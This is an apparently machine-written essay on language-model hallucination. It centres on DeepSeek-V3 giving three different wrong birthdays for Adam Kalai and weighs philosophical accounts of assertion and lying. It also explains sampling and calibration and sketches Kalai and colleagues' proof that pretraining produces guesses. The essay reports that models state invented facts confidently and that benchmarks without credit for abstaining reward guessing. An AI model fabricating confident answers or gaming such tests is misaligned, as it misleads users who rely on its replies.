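# Which concepts of assertion and falsehood fit what language models do when they invent facts

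## The case to be described and the words on offer

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on them. The models rarely get facts wrong when many documents repeat them, such as the capitals of countries. On more obscure subjects, a model will sometimes cite a book that its supposed author never wrote, describe a court case that never took place, or give a wrong date of birth, all in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. A neutral name for such a detail is an invented fact, meaning a specific claim that a model states as true but that is false or has no basis. Engineers mostly call it a hallucination. Other people call it a lie, bullshit, confabulation or plain error, and each of these words implies a different account of what went wrong and whose fault it was.

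Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 the same question three times: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" Kalai is a computer scientist and the paper's first author. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. The model replied 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

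The case is useful because it is simple. The model had no document to misread, and nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. Its replies contained no hedge and were inconsistent with one another. The inconsistency is odd by human standards, since someone who misremembers a birthday, or lies about it competently, tends to give the same wrong date twice.

Other models do the same with more detailed facts. When the researchers asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong, and two of the three also named the wrong university. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer systems did no better in November 2025 with the initials PGGB, and that none mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient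 Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers have the program predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust it so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The resulting model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could follow. To get a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

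p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". As a made-up example, suppose a model answering the birthday question gives "03" a probability of 0.05 and, after "03", gives "07" a probability of 0.08. Ignoring the hyphen, the reply 03-07 has a probability of 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or one in 250.

The software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is called sampling. This is why one question could get three different dates. If the software had always taken the most likely token (greedy decoding), DeepSeek-V3 would very likely have repeated a single date, and the result would have looked much more like a settled mistake, even though the underlying probabilities would have been the same.

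Three draws are also some evidence about those probabilities. If the model had put 90% on one date, the chance of getting three different dates would have been under 3%. If it had spread its probability evenly over the year, the chance would have been about 99%. The actual distribution was probably somewhere in between, because 1 January looks more like a default than a random pick, but it is unlikely that any single date had nearly all of the probability.

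A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer. The assistant can abstain from answering, for example by replying "I don't know". Mechanically, this reply is a string of tokens like any other, and the model produces it when its probability is high enough.

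How often that happens varies a great deal, even between models that know about equally much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini and the newer model got nearly the same share of questions right. On the rest, o4-mini mostly guessed, while the newer model abstained about two-thirds of the time. Kalai and colleagues trace such guessing partly to tests that give no credit for abstaining. In late 2026, knowing more and guessing less still don't always go together. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third overall, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude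 Opus 5.5.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it gives to an answer or the way it words the answer. Since one answer has many wordings ("3 July", "July 3rd"), researchers often estimate its probability by sampling many replies and taking the share that agree in meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the second sense and count a reply as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By that standard "03-07" is confident, even though its probability may well have been below 1% and the user had no way of telling.

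A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = t) = t for every t. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, borrow A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on 30% of the days on which she announces a 30% chance of rain. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, so a score of zero is perfect.

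A well-calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. A model that gave each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated about birthdays, but if it had to name a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. Calibration does provide a usable signal that the date is a guess.

Base models tend to have that signal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from four families on four sets of questions and found that base models, even quite small ones, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning and post-training could each disrupt this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a plot in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, and noticeably less so afterwards.

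The evidence that post-training worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is decent but mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with and without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example instructions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found worse calibration in five of eight model pairs and better calibration in three, with the error roughly halved in two of those three. Its models sorted users' requests into categories, and its measure of confidence was approximate, so I would not rely on it for questions about birthdays.

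 It does, though, count against treating the loss as automatic.

### Five descriptions

Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), a column on English usage, answers a reader who had seen reports of ChatGPT "hallucinating" lines by Mark Twain. The reader thought the chatbot was lying. Many people have had the same reaction, but there are other words to choose from besides "hallucinating" and "lying."

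"Error" is the thinnest description. It means that the output fails some standard of correctness, and it leaves the cause open.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, and many definitions also require an intent to deceive. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applies this to models by limiting lying to cases where the model has the true answer but an instruction or incentive pushes it towards a false one.

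Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the idea to language models and treats hallucination as one form of it, so the two words are not always used as alternatives.

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defend applying the term to invented text because such text seems to rest on something real, just as a hallucination feels like a real perception.

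In clinical use, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account while believing it. Researchers already apply the word to language models in different senses. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident wrong answers that persist through every rephrasing of the question they try. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use it for any fluent, plausible and false scientific text. They made their examples by having a model deliberately corrupt correct answers from a Reddit science forum, which is far from honestly filling a gap in memory.

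The table gives what each word ordinarily implies about a human speaker.

| Description | Belief | Concern for truth | Awareness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Usually believes the claim | Left open | Usually unaware of the mistake | Depends on how careful the speaker was |
| Lie | Believes the claim is false | Tracks the truth in order to depart from it | Aware of saying what they disbelieve | Blame for the falsehood, and for any deceit |
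| Bullshit | May have no belief either way | None | May not know whether the claim is true | Blame for not caring |
| Hallucination | Often takes the perception for real | Can be intact | Often unaware that nothing is there | Usually excused |
| Confabulation | Believes the claim | Can be intact | Unaware of having filled a gap | Usually excused |

We can't tell from three wrong dates which row fits DeepSeek-V3, because nearly every cell concerns the speaker's state of mind or duties, and the replies contain only days and months. Researchers also don't agree on which word they prefer. In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred a sixth word, "fabrication".

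### How "hallucination" entered the field

Early computer vision treated hallucination as an asset, according to both Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, and Maleki and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*. Pearson discusses Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis, which described a network that turned random input into clean, plausible fingerprint patterns and called that step "hallucination". Around 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word for sharpening blurred pictures of faces, where their program had to supply pixels that the original lacked. In this sense, all the added detail is hallucinated, including any that happens to match the real face.

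Text processing had an older, negative use of "hallucination". In 1982 John Tait complained that FRUMP, an early program for analysing text, found matches for its expectations in a document regardless of the document's contents. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". He thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Pearson's impression is that computer scientists coined the word more than once.

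The current usage of "hallucination" developed in machine translation, where researchers in the late 2010s applied the word to translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers adopted it next (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*). By 2020 it covered any passage in a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. Ji and colleagues' survey still defined it as content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and divided it into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. General-purpose chatbots came later, and they often answer without being given a source. Researchers broadened "source" to include general knowledge of the world, and in many papers "hallucination" now means any fluent falsehood.

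The older and newer senses of "hallucination" can give opposite verdicts. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions might not, because it is true. The birthday case has no source text to contradict, so it falls outside the strict older definition, yet it is now a textbook example of hallucination. Liu and colleagues propose that every study should specify the "world" against which it judges claims, and count as hallucination any claim that is false in that world. This would make measurements clearer, but it would also make "hallucination" close to a synonym for factual error.

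### Three questions about a word

Disputes over these terms tend to mix three questions: whether a word is literally true of language models, whether it predicts what they do, and whether using it has good effects. The first depends on what lying, perceiving or believing requires. The second depends on the results of experiments with models, and the third on how readers and courts respond to the word.

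*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports the most familiar complaint about "hallucination", that hallucinations are false perceptions and a language model perceives nothing. This complaint concerns only whether the word is literally true of models and does not address the other two questions. It also raises a problem for some of the people who make it, because "bullshit", the replacement many critics favour, is just as much a word for human conduct, as David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan have pointed out. Gunkel and Coghlan accept metaphor and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better metaphors than "bullshit".

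"Confabulation" can be a metaphor and still support predictions. As Kim and colleagues define it, the term requires no memory or belief, but it leads to the testable prediction that rephrasing the question will not help much and that supplying the missing fact is more likely to. "Error" is literally true of all three birthday replies, but it gives us no basis for predicting whether a fourth attempt would produce a fourth date.

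A word's effect on readers is separate from its accuracy. An article from the United Nations University objects that "hallucination" mystifies the problem. Pearson complains that the word presents falsehoods as lapses in an otherwise reliable reporter, whereas "bullshit" reminds people that the system is always producing something that sounds right. If "bullshit" led more readers to check the date, that would be a reason to use it in a newspaper, but it would not be evidence about what happened inside DeepSeek-V3. Pearson nearly made a similar mistake about the history of "hallucination". Because the word is so convenient for selling AI, he was tempted to think its inventors had chosen it for that purpose. He gave up the theory after reading Tait, who used the word to complain about bad software, and Mjolsness, who used it for a method of cleaning up fingerprints.

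## What it takes to assert something, and whether a language model does

On most definitions a lie is a kind of assertion, so whether DeepSeek-V3 lied about Kalai's birthday depends partly on whether it asserted anything. As a reply to the question, "03-07" expresses the proposition that Kalai's birthday is 3 July. But people can express a proposition without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining, and neither has someone who says "It is raining" to test a microphone. The logician Gottlob Frege used the term "assertoric force" for what an assertion adds to the proposition it expresses, and philosophers still disagree about what that is.

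A common first answer is that to assert a proposition is to present it as true. This works as a rough description, but *Assertion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why it is inadequate as a theory. If "present" has a weak sense, the definition is too broad, because a guess or an obsolete label on a bottle also presents something as true. If it has a stronger sense, it seems to mean "assert", which makes the definition circular. Most theories therefore add something about the speaker's mind, the rules of the practice or the effect on the conversation.

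### Beliefs and intentions

In 1957 Paul Grice analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something. With little change, his analysis gives a definition of assertion. A speaker asserts p if there is a hearer such that:

1. the speaker intends the utterance to make the hearer believe p;
2. the speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention;
3. the speaker intends the hearer to believe p at least partly because of that intention.

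The last clause separates telling from showing. If I leave a friend's passport open on a table, a visitor may learn the friend's birthday, but I haven't told anyone anything.

John Searle thought Grice was wrong to require that a speaker intend to be believed. Someone who repeats a denial to a hostile questioner is still asserting it, even if she has no hope of convincing anybody. In Searle's version, the speaker intends the hearer to understand that she is vouching for p, and to understand this by recognising that intention.

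The birthday reply probably fails Grice's and Searle's tests, which both require the speaker to have an intention about the hearer's mind. A user could easily come to believe "3 July" because she took the reply as an attempt to tell her, but that doesn't show that the model had such an intention. The three inconsistent dates don't rule one out, since a program that starts afresh each time could in principle form a new intention each time. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite experiments that found internal states slightly like intentions. These states represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and make a model perform the task when researchers activate them. But a state that makes a model answer is very different from an intention that the user believe the answer by recognising that intention.

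Max Black and Donald Davidson made the less demanding suggestion that a speaker who asserts p represents herself as believing p. The main evidence for this is G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet is absurd as a sincere statement.

Language models also treat such sentences as absurd. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) built sentences of this form from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say them sincerely. Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, below ordinary ones and above outright contradictions. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet instead of asserting it, the acceptance rate rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for those that didn't.

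The researchers then asked the models which sentences a speaker could say in a given state of mind, and separately which states of mind a speaker of a given sentence could be in. The two sets of answers didn't match. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written-out reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Their questions were about Robin, so we can't tell from the results whether a model that outputs "03-07" represents itself as believing it. The results do show that a model's good judgements about assertion are weak evidence that it makes assertions itself.

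### A rule about knowledge

Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert p only if one knows p. An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Rival proposals replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief.

*Assertion* (2017), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the main arguments for the knowledge rule, which many philosophers find unconvincing. One is that "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion. Another is that someone with a lottery ticket shouldn't flatly say "My ticket lost" just because the odds were terrible. Similarly, a model with no information about Kalai could output "Kalai's birthday is not 3 July" with about a 364 in 365 chance of being right, but the knowledge rule would still forbid it.

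The reply "03-07" breaks the truth rule because the date is wrong. It also breaks the knowledge rule, since nobody can know a falsehood, and almost certainly the justification rule, given how much the model's answers varied. It might satisfy the belief rule, if the model has beliefs. But whether the reply is an assertion depends on whether any such rule applies to DeepSeek-V3, not on whether the reply follows it.

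Kalai and colleagues asked for the date only if the model knew it, which more or less wrote Williamson's rule into the request. But stating a rule does not by itself put anyone under it. If I taped a note to a clock telling it to show the time only when it is right, the note would not bind the clock. Unlike the clock, a model can change its output in response to the instruction, but being bound by the rule may take more than that.

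*The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that the rule applies to language models. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. According to the paper, the model thereby makes an assertion that claims knowledge, and leads the user to rely on it. Most users would take the reply that way. But the paper assumes that the words have the same force as they would if a colleague said them, and sceptics dispute this.

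### Commitment

C. S. Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract. Robert Brandom and others later developed the idea that an asserter takes on a commitment. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* gives the most precise version, which divides commitment into accountability and discursive responsibility. Accountability means that others may criticise or otherwise sanction the speaker if the claim is false. Discursive responsibility means that the speaker has to answer legitimate challenges by defending the claim or taking it back. To assert a proposition, a speaker must take on both by explicitly presenting it as true.

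One way to tell an assertion from a guess is to ask "Is that true?" Someone who said "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can reply that they don't know and only think it likely, but someone who said "Luca kissed Mara" can't dismiss the question that way. The birthday reply has no "I guess" in front of it, so by this test it looks like an assertion, and the user can fairly ask whether it is true.

Chatbots also tend to respond to such questions as an asserter should, with reasons or a retraction. I don't think this settles much, because being committed to a claim depends on being responsible for it, not on how one usually responds. A witness who refuses to answer questions is still responsible for her testimony, and a program could defend every claim well without being responsible for any of them. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton makes this point by distinguishing responsiveness to norms from ownership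 of them. On Leighton's view, language models revise their output when corrected, but do not treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

This also explains why arguments about whether a model's words refer to anything help little here. Poibeau observes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can refer successfully and still produce a false proposition. Even if "Kalai" refers to the right computer scientist, we still wouldn't know who is responsible for the date being correct.

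### Changing what the conversation takes for granted

Robert Stalnaker modelled conversation as a process of ruling out possibilities. The participants share a common ground, the propositions they take for granted for the purposes of the conversation. Let C be the set of possible situations in which all of these are true. If someone asserts p and the others accept it, the set shrinks to

C′ = C ∩ p

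which contains only the situations in C where p is true. *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives the example of Betty, who reads the weather forecast and tells Barney that it will be warm enough for swimming. The two of them then drop every situation in which it is too cold.

The birthday reply does this easily. Before it, Kalai's birthday could have been any day of the year, and a user who accepts the reply is left with one. The reply similarly narrows the model's likely later replies, because the model generates them from text that now includes it. If the user then asked for Kalai's star sign, DeepSeek-V3 would probably reply "Cancer".

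Stalnaker acknowledged that assumptions and conjectures change the common ground in the same way assertions do. "Suppose his birthday is 3 July" would also let us conclude that his star sign is Cancer. So the reply passes this test because the test is easy. The test cannot distinguish an assertion from a guess, which is much of what we want to know when a model invents a fact.

### Can anyone sanction a model?

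Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current language models do not assert. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning roughly that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. They also require that the agents it interacts with be able to sanction it.

Base models lack descriptive functions, because in pretraining a likely continuation of "Kalai was born on" counts as a success whether or not it is true. Fine-tuning for correctness, or for groundedness (keeping to what a source supports), may give models these functions. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that even these fine-tuned models are not open to sanction. They allow that a person can make a proxy assertion through an AI system, as a company does through a spokesperson.

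Whether DeepSeek-V3's answers have a descriptive function depends on what its post-training rewarded. If the rewards resembled marks in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, the answers could have a descriptive function and still serve as guesses. Examiners expect candidates to guess and don't feel deceived when they do, but someone who simply asks for a birthday has no reason to expect a guess.

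The argument about sanction is more contentious. As Williams and Bayne report it, sanction requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users plainly form views about which chatbots to trust. Butlin and Viebahn also grant that some models may be sensitive to such judgements, because human raters' assessments shape the models in training. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a model.

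To show why this matters, they imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. When enough people press it to report a wrong temperature, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but nobody has punished it, and it still isn't asserting that the temperature is 20 degrees.

Retraining a model looks a lot like recalibrating the thermometer, because it changes future output, perhaps in response to complaints, without obviously penalizing the model. Users also usually influence retraining only indirectly. The user who received the wrong birthday can press a thumbs-down button, but this will have an effect only later, if the developer uses her rating to train another version. She can correct the model more directly in the chat. DeepSeek-V3 would probably withdraw 03-07 if she said it was wrong, but the next user could get the same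 date unless the system keeps a record between chats. So neither retraining nor correction amounts to a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense.

It is less clear that their sense is the right one. For Marsili, accountability concerns what others are permitted to do to a speaker, and that definition doesn't require the criticism to hurt. A dying man who tells his family where he hid some money has certainly asserted something, even though he won't be around to lose their trust. The best reply is probably that he still cares about his family and what they think of him. This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's view, since they suggest that a system with interests would need to be conscious or to care about something. But then the thermometer and the model fail to assert because of the kind of thing they are, and the explanation depends less on the practice of sanctioning. Anyone who thinks that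 a model could have interests, or that an asserter doesn't need them, has little reason to accept that the model fails to assert.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think there is a strong case both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. In favour, they note that chatbots are arguably meant to be informative, and that people would not use them as they do if the replies were not informative often enough. The same chatbot also seems to perform different acts, such as asking a question, issuing a warning or writing a story. Researchers who complain about hallucination don't complain about false sentences in the story, so they are assuming that only some outputs present things as facts. Finally, chatbots defend, explain and retract what they say much as asserters do.

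Against this, they list four objections:

- Models may not understand their own sentences, especially if they have learned only from text.
- They may lack beliefs and intentions.
- They may be unable to keep track of what the hearer thinks.
- The norms of assertion may not apply to them.

If we deny outright that chatbots make assertions, we leave the appeal of the idea unexplained, but if we accept it, we have to answer all four objections. Williams and Bayne respond to this dilemma by denying that assertion is all or nothing.

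They compare chatbots to a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" She only partly understands what she is doing, and may not grasp that other people can have false beliefs. It would be odd to say that she has told her parents nothing, but also odd to treat her as a witness. They call this proto-assertion, and think that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths, such as being far better at explaining and defending a claim. The self-calibrating thermometer does not qualify, because it can't defend its readings, switch to telling stories or do most of the other things that make a chatbot resemble a speaker.

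Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have argued that speech acts don't come in degrees, so someone either has or hasn't made a promise or a bet. This is plausible for adults placing bets, but Williams and Bayne seem right that it is much less plausible for children, who must somehow get from babbling to asserting.

My main reservation about proto-assertion is practical. Adults make allowances for toddlers because toddlers' limitations are obvious from how they talk, but "03-07" looks the same whether or not the model has the date right. The category also doesn't settle individual cases. If DeepSeek-V3 proto-asserted a false date, we would still have to ask which ingredients of assertion were present before calling the reply anything like a lie.

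### Respect and theory of mind

A more radical objection comes from ethics. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word to someone as part of a shared inquiry. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
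3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that model cases of successful assertion do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It doesn't require admiration. Liars can still assert on this account, because they are able to cooperate even when they don't.

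Almotahari gives an unusual argument for step 2. When two parties depend on each other's cooperation and one respects the other, the respected party ought to return that respect, or else they are "mooching". People don't owe language models this kind of respect, so language models don't have it for people. The argument is also meant to block the reply that models make "quasi-assertions", which work just as well as assertions but don't require human psychology. If a model had any state that played the role of respect, users would owe it something in return.

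Almotahari's argument depends on what users owe to models, not on how often models are right, so a model that reliably abstained would fare no better in it than one that invents birthdays. The birthday case therefore fits the argument less well than it first seems to, even though the user asked for a date only if the model knew it and a cooperative speaker would have replied "I don't know". This reliance on what users owe is the argument's weak point, because someone who thought that a model does weigh users' goals could reverse the reasoning and conclude that users owe it some respect. Or they could doubt that a disposition to weigh users' goals always creates a debt.

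In a similar spirit, David Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack, so chatbots can produce only "loose talk".

Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* reaches the same conclusion, starting from Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, in Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely explanation is that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation alone fits equally well with the theory that prayer brings rain.

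According to Pearl, standard deep learning systems, including language models, work only with correlations and so cannot understand causes. Tiehen adds that a theory of mind, the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, is a theory about causes. A system without a theory of mind cannot form intentions about anyone's beliefs, and on a Gricean view such intentions are necessary for speech acts. The argument leaves open whether models can have other kinds of intentions.

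Language models do fairly well on theory-of-mind tests, which is an obvious problem for Tiehen's view. Tiehen replies that they do this by some means other than a causal theory of minds. Zheng and colleagues' findings give this some support, because the models they tested judged Robin's statements sensibly without reasoning consistently about Robin.

The claim about causes is harder to defend. The text that models learn from is full of causal statements and reports of experiments, and models that work as agents also act and observe the results. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers disagree with Pearl, and takes the claim largely for granted to see what follows from it. Even if the claim is true, the conclusion about assertion holds only for theories like Grice's, not for those that define assertion by commitment or by its effect on the common ground.

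### Make-believe

If models don't assert, we need to explain what people are doing when they ask a chatbot a question and act on the reply. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that these people are playing a game of make-believe. On this view, the replies are literally meaningless, because nobody intended them and the system isn't following linguistic conventions, but they have meaning within the game.

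The classic example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had believed the computer was a new kind of person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

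Games of this kind can still teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites others to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where Crotone is. Philosophers call this prop-oriented make-believe, because the players use the game to learn about the prop itself, in this case Italy. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We pretend that a calculator answers questions, which is useful because its output reliably matches the correct sums.

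So a user who copies "3 July" into her calendar is pretending, at most, that someone told her the date, not that the date is right. Playing this game misleads her because the model, unlike the calculator, is unreliable on this subject.

Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, chatbots differ from calculators only in how convincing they are, whereas chatbots seem substantively closer to real speakers. The account also doesn't cover everyone, since Mallory accepts that a person arguing with a bot on Twitter is not playing a game and would deny playing one. Krueger and Roberts (2024) also defend a make-believe account of emotional conversations in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*. Make-believe seems more plausible there than for someone who just wants a fact and gives no thought to who is supplying it.

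### Asserting in one sense and not in another

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, without choosing one theory as correct. According to Marsili, this is why people feel that language models assert in one sense but not in another. Williams and Bayne instead hold that there is one capacity for assertion and that chatbots have part of it. A stronger position, listed in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "assertion" does not pick out any single interesting act.

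The birthday reply is a good example for Marsili. It changes what a trusting user takes for granted, and its wording invites the same challenges as a flat claim. It probably has no Gricean intention behind it, and I doubt that DeepSeek-V3 itself bears any responsibility for the date. I find these separate answers more informative than a single yes or no, as long as people say which sense of assertion they need. The effect on the conversation is enough to explain how the user came to believe the date, but blaming the model for it requires accountability.

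If DeepSeek-V3 asserted nothing, then it didn't lie, on any definition that makes a lie an assertion, but the date can still be false. Leighton gives the example of a note reading "It's raining", which someone scribbled absent-mindedly, without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passer-by may still take it as information about the weather. If the sky is clear, the note is wrong and misleads the passer-by. Maps and scientific models can also be incorrect without being anyone's assertion at the moment of use.

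Mallory can't call "03-07" false in the ordinary way, because the fictionalist account treats it as literally meaningless, and a meaningless string is neither true nor false. It is false only within the game of make-believe. But the belief the user takes away from it is false in the ordinary way, so the account only moves the mistake from the output to the user's belief.

Misleading someone, if it means causing a false belief, doesn't require an assertion either, since a stopped clock can do it. Deceiving someone, in the sense that matters for lying, usually requires an intention, and the reply alone gives no evidence of one. Even if DeepSeek-V3 did assert the date, the reply would be a lie only if the model also believed that Kalai's birthday was not 3 July. Three different answers to the same question could equally come from a model with no belief about his birthday.

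## Error: how training produces confident guesses

Calling "03-07" an error doesn't explain how DeepSeek-V3 came to produce it. The word is more useful with an account of why such errors happen. In the best-known account, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes a model guess about facts it had no way to learn, and that developers have little reason to train the guessing out because the tests they compete on reward it. The claim about pretraining is a theorem, while the one about tests is a plausible hypothesis with some experimental support.

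### Writing and marking

Kalai and colleagues call the task of marking statements as valid or invalid the Is-It-Valid problem. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate when writing its own statements is at least roughly double its error rate on this problem.

The proof starts with a set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. It generously assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Half of the marking test consists of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns each text a probability. A text counts as marked "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

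err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the marking test that the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

There are two ways to make a marking mistake, and both have a cost in writing:

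- The model gives a false text a probability above 1/|E|, and so marks it valid. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much.
- The model gives valid texts too little probability, and so marks them as errors. Valid texts fill only half of the test, so these texts have twice as large a share of the training text as they have of the test. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's output consists of low-probability texts. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be false.

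A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone whose birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore marks every date as an error, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

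Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to all the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would make it fit the training text better, and training would tend to find that change. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and fit its training text very badly. The theorem therefore implies that a model which closely matches its training text will invent facts wherever it can't tell valid statements from errors, but not that every language model must invent facts.

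δ measures only how closely a model's output resembles its training text, so this does not show that calibration is a defect. An assistant that abstained whenever it did not know a date would do badly on δ, but its expressed confidence could still closely match its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will face a fact that was missing from its training data, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for gauging how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a species she hasn't logged is roughly 20%.

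For facts, the equivalent figure is the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The result covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a 20% singleton rate. If N is a billion, the next two terms subtract about 0.55 and 0.50 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the bound falls below 8%. They also show that some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about sr, so for large N the estimate is nearly exact.

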